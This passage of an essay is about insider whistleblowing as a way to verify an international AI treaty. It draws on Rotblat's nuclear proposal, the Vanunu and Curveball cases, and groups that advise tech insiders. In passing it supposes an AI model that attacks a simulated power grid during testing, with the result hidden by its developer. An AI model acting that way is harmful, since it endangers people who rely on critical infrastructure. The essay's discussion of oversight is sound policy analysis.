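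The idea comes from nuclear disarmament. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, called it "societal verification". Inspectors can count missile silos, but they might miss a few hidden warheads. Hiding them takes many people, any of whom might talk. In *A Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1993), Rotblat proposed that a disarmament treaty should oblige every state to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. A scientist who did so would be obeying national law. Under a similar treaty on AI, China would have promised in advance not to prosecute the colleague in Hangzhou.

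In some ways, relying on insiders to report violations suits an AI treaty better than a nuclear one. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, which an employee may know. But the treaty would depend on enough employees knowing, and a developer that gives more of its research to AI agents needs fewer people who could report a violation.

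### The case of Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu's experience is a hard test for Rotblat's proposal. Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985 and secretly photographed the site. The next year he gave his account to *The Sunday Times* in London, which had nuclear experts question him and study the photographs. Before the newspaper published the story on 5 October 1986, an Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 Israel forbade him to leave the country.

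Vanunu's photographs let outside experts conclude that Israel had far more warheads than most had assumed, but no authority could act on what he revealed. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not violated it, and international inspectors had no right to enter Dimona. Israel kept its weapons and its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it had them. Britain and Italy failed to protect Vanunu, although he was on their soil when the operation against him began.

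Under Rotblat's proposal, Israel would have signed a treaty, and Vanunu could have gone to an international office instead of a newspaper. That office would have had the authority to receive his report and perhaps to act on it. Whether the treaty would have protected him is less certain, because a government willing to break a treaty's main promise would probably also break its promise to leave whistleblowers alone. The treaty could partly make up for this by requiring other members to give whistleblowers asylum and by treating the arrest of one as grounds for an immediate inspection. These measures would not have freed Vanunu, but his abduction would have had worse consequences for Israel.

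### Fabricated reports, spying and retaliation

People may lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used the story in its case for the 2003 invasion, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made it up. German officials had protected him by sending the Americans reports but giving them little access to him, so the analysts who relied on him had hardly any chance to question him.

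An agency that receives a summary of the engineer's report would be in a similar position. It should therefore treat the summary only as a reason to investigate, and should not count two summaries as two sources if both came from her. False reports also do less damage when officials can check them easily. If the AI Office repeats the grid test and nothing happens, the company has lost some time. A false report about a secret data centre could do far more harm if a rival government responded with sanctions or an attack.

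Governments will also object that a reporting programme amounts to espionage. This concern has some basis, since an intelligence service could pose as the treaty's hotline and ask for source code. A treaty could address much of it by limiting reports to a few facts, such as how much computing power a training run used, and by sending them to an international body instead of a rival state. The body would not need the model's weights. Some governments would still suspect, sometimes correctly, that its staff were working for someone else.

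Retaliation is the hardest problem, because a determined state can reach people abroad, as Vanunu's case shows. One answer is to make it hard to tell who made a report. If inspectors privately interviewed 50 randomly chosen employees at every large laboratory each year, the company could not tell which of them had mentioned a hidden test. This would protect someone in Hangzhou better than a hotline would, as long as the interviews were private. But unlike a hotline, it would require China to let the inspectors in.

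### Private groups that advise insiders

Until governments build better channels, an insider can take the same report to several countries herself. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, did this in 2021 with lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, an American non-profit. They filed her documents with the SEC, and within five weeks she testified to the US Senate, a committee of the British Parliament and the European Parliament, without needing US authorities to forward her report.

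Other groups specialise in helping AI or technology staff. AIWI, which advised on the AI Office's reporting tool, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask outside experts questions without giving their names or revealing confidential material. The engineer could ask whether it is unusual for a model to attack a simulated grid before she risks her job. Psst.org, another non-profit, stores encrypted statements from workers and looks for others with the same concern, so that they can come forward together. This is especially useful when each of them has seen only part of the problem.

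Such groups can also find the insider a lawyer in each country involved, which officials rarely do. One lawyer is unlikely to know whether the engineer's email would be lawful in each of Britain, China and Singapore.

They can't give anyone their job back or order a company to produce its logs. Talking to them may also carry risks. Under British law, a conversation with one of their technical experts might count as a disclosure to an outsider, unlike a request to a lawyer for legal advice. The Whistleblower Directive protects individuals who help a reporter in a work-related context, such as a colleague, but not organisations. France extended this protection to non-profit groups in 2022.

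Under Chinese secrecy law, an adviser abroad also counts as a foreign recipient of anything the colleague in Hangzhou shares. He could ask in general terms how to report a dangerous test, without describing the one he saw, and he should probably do so before sending any files.
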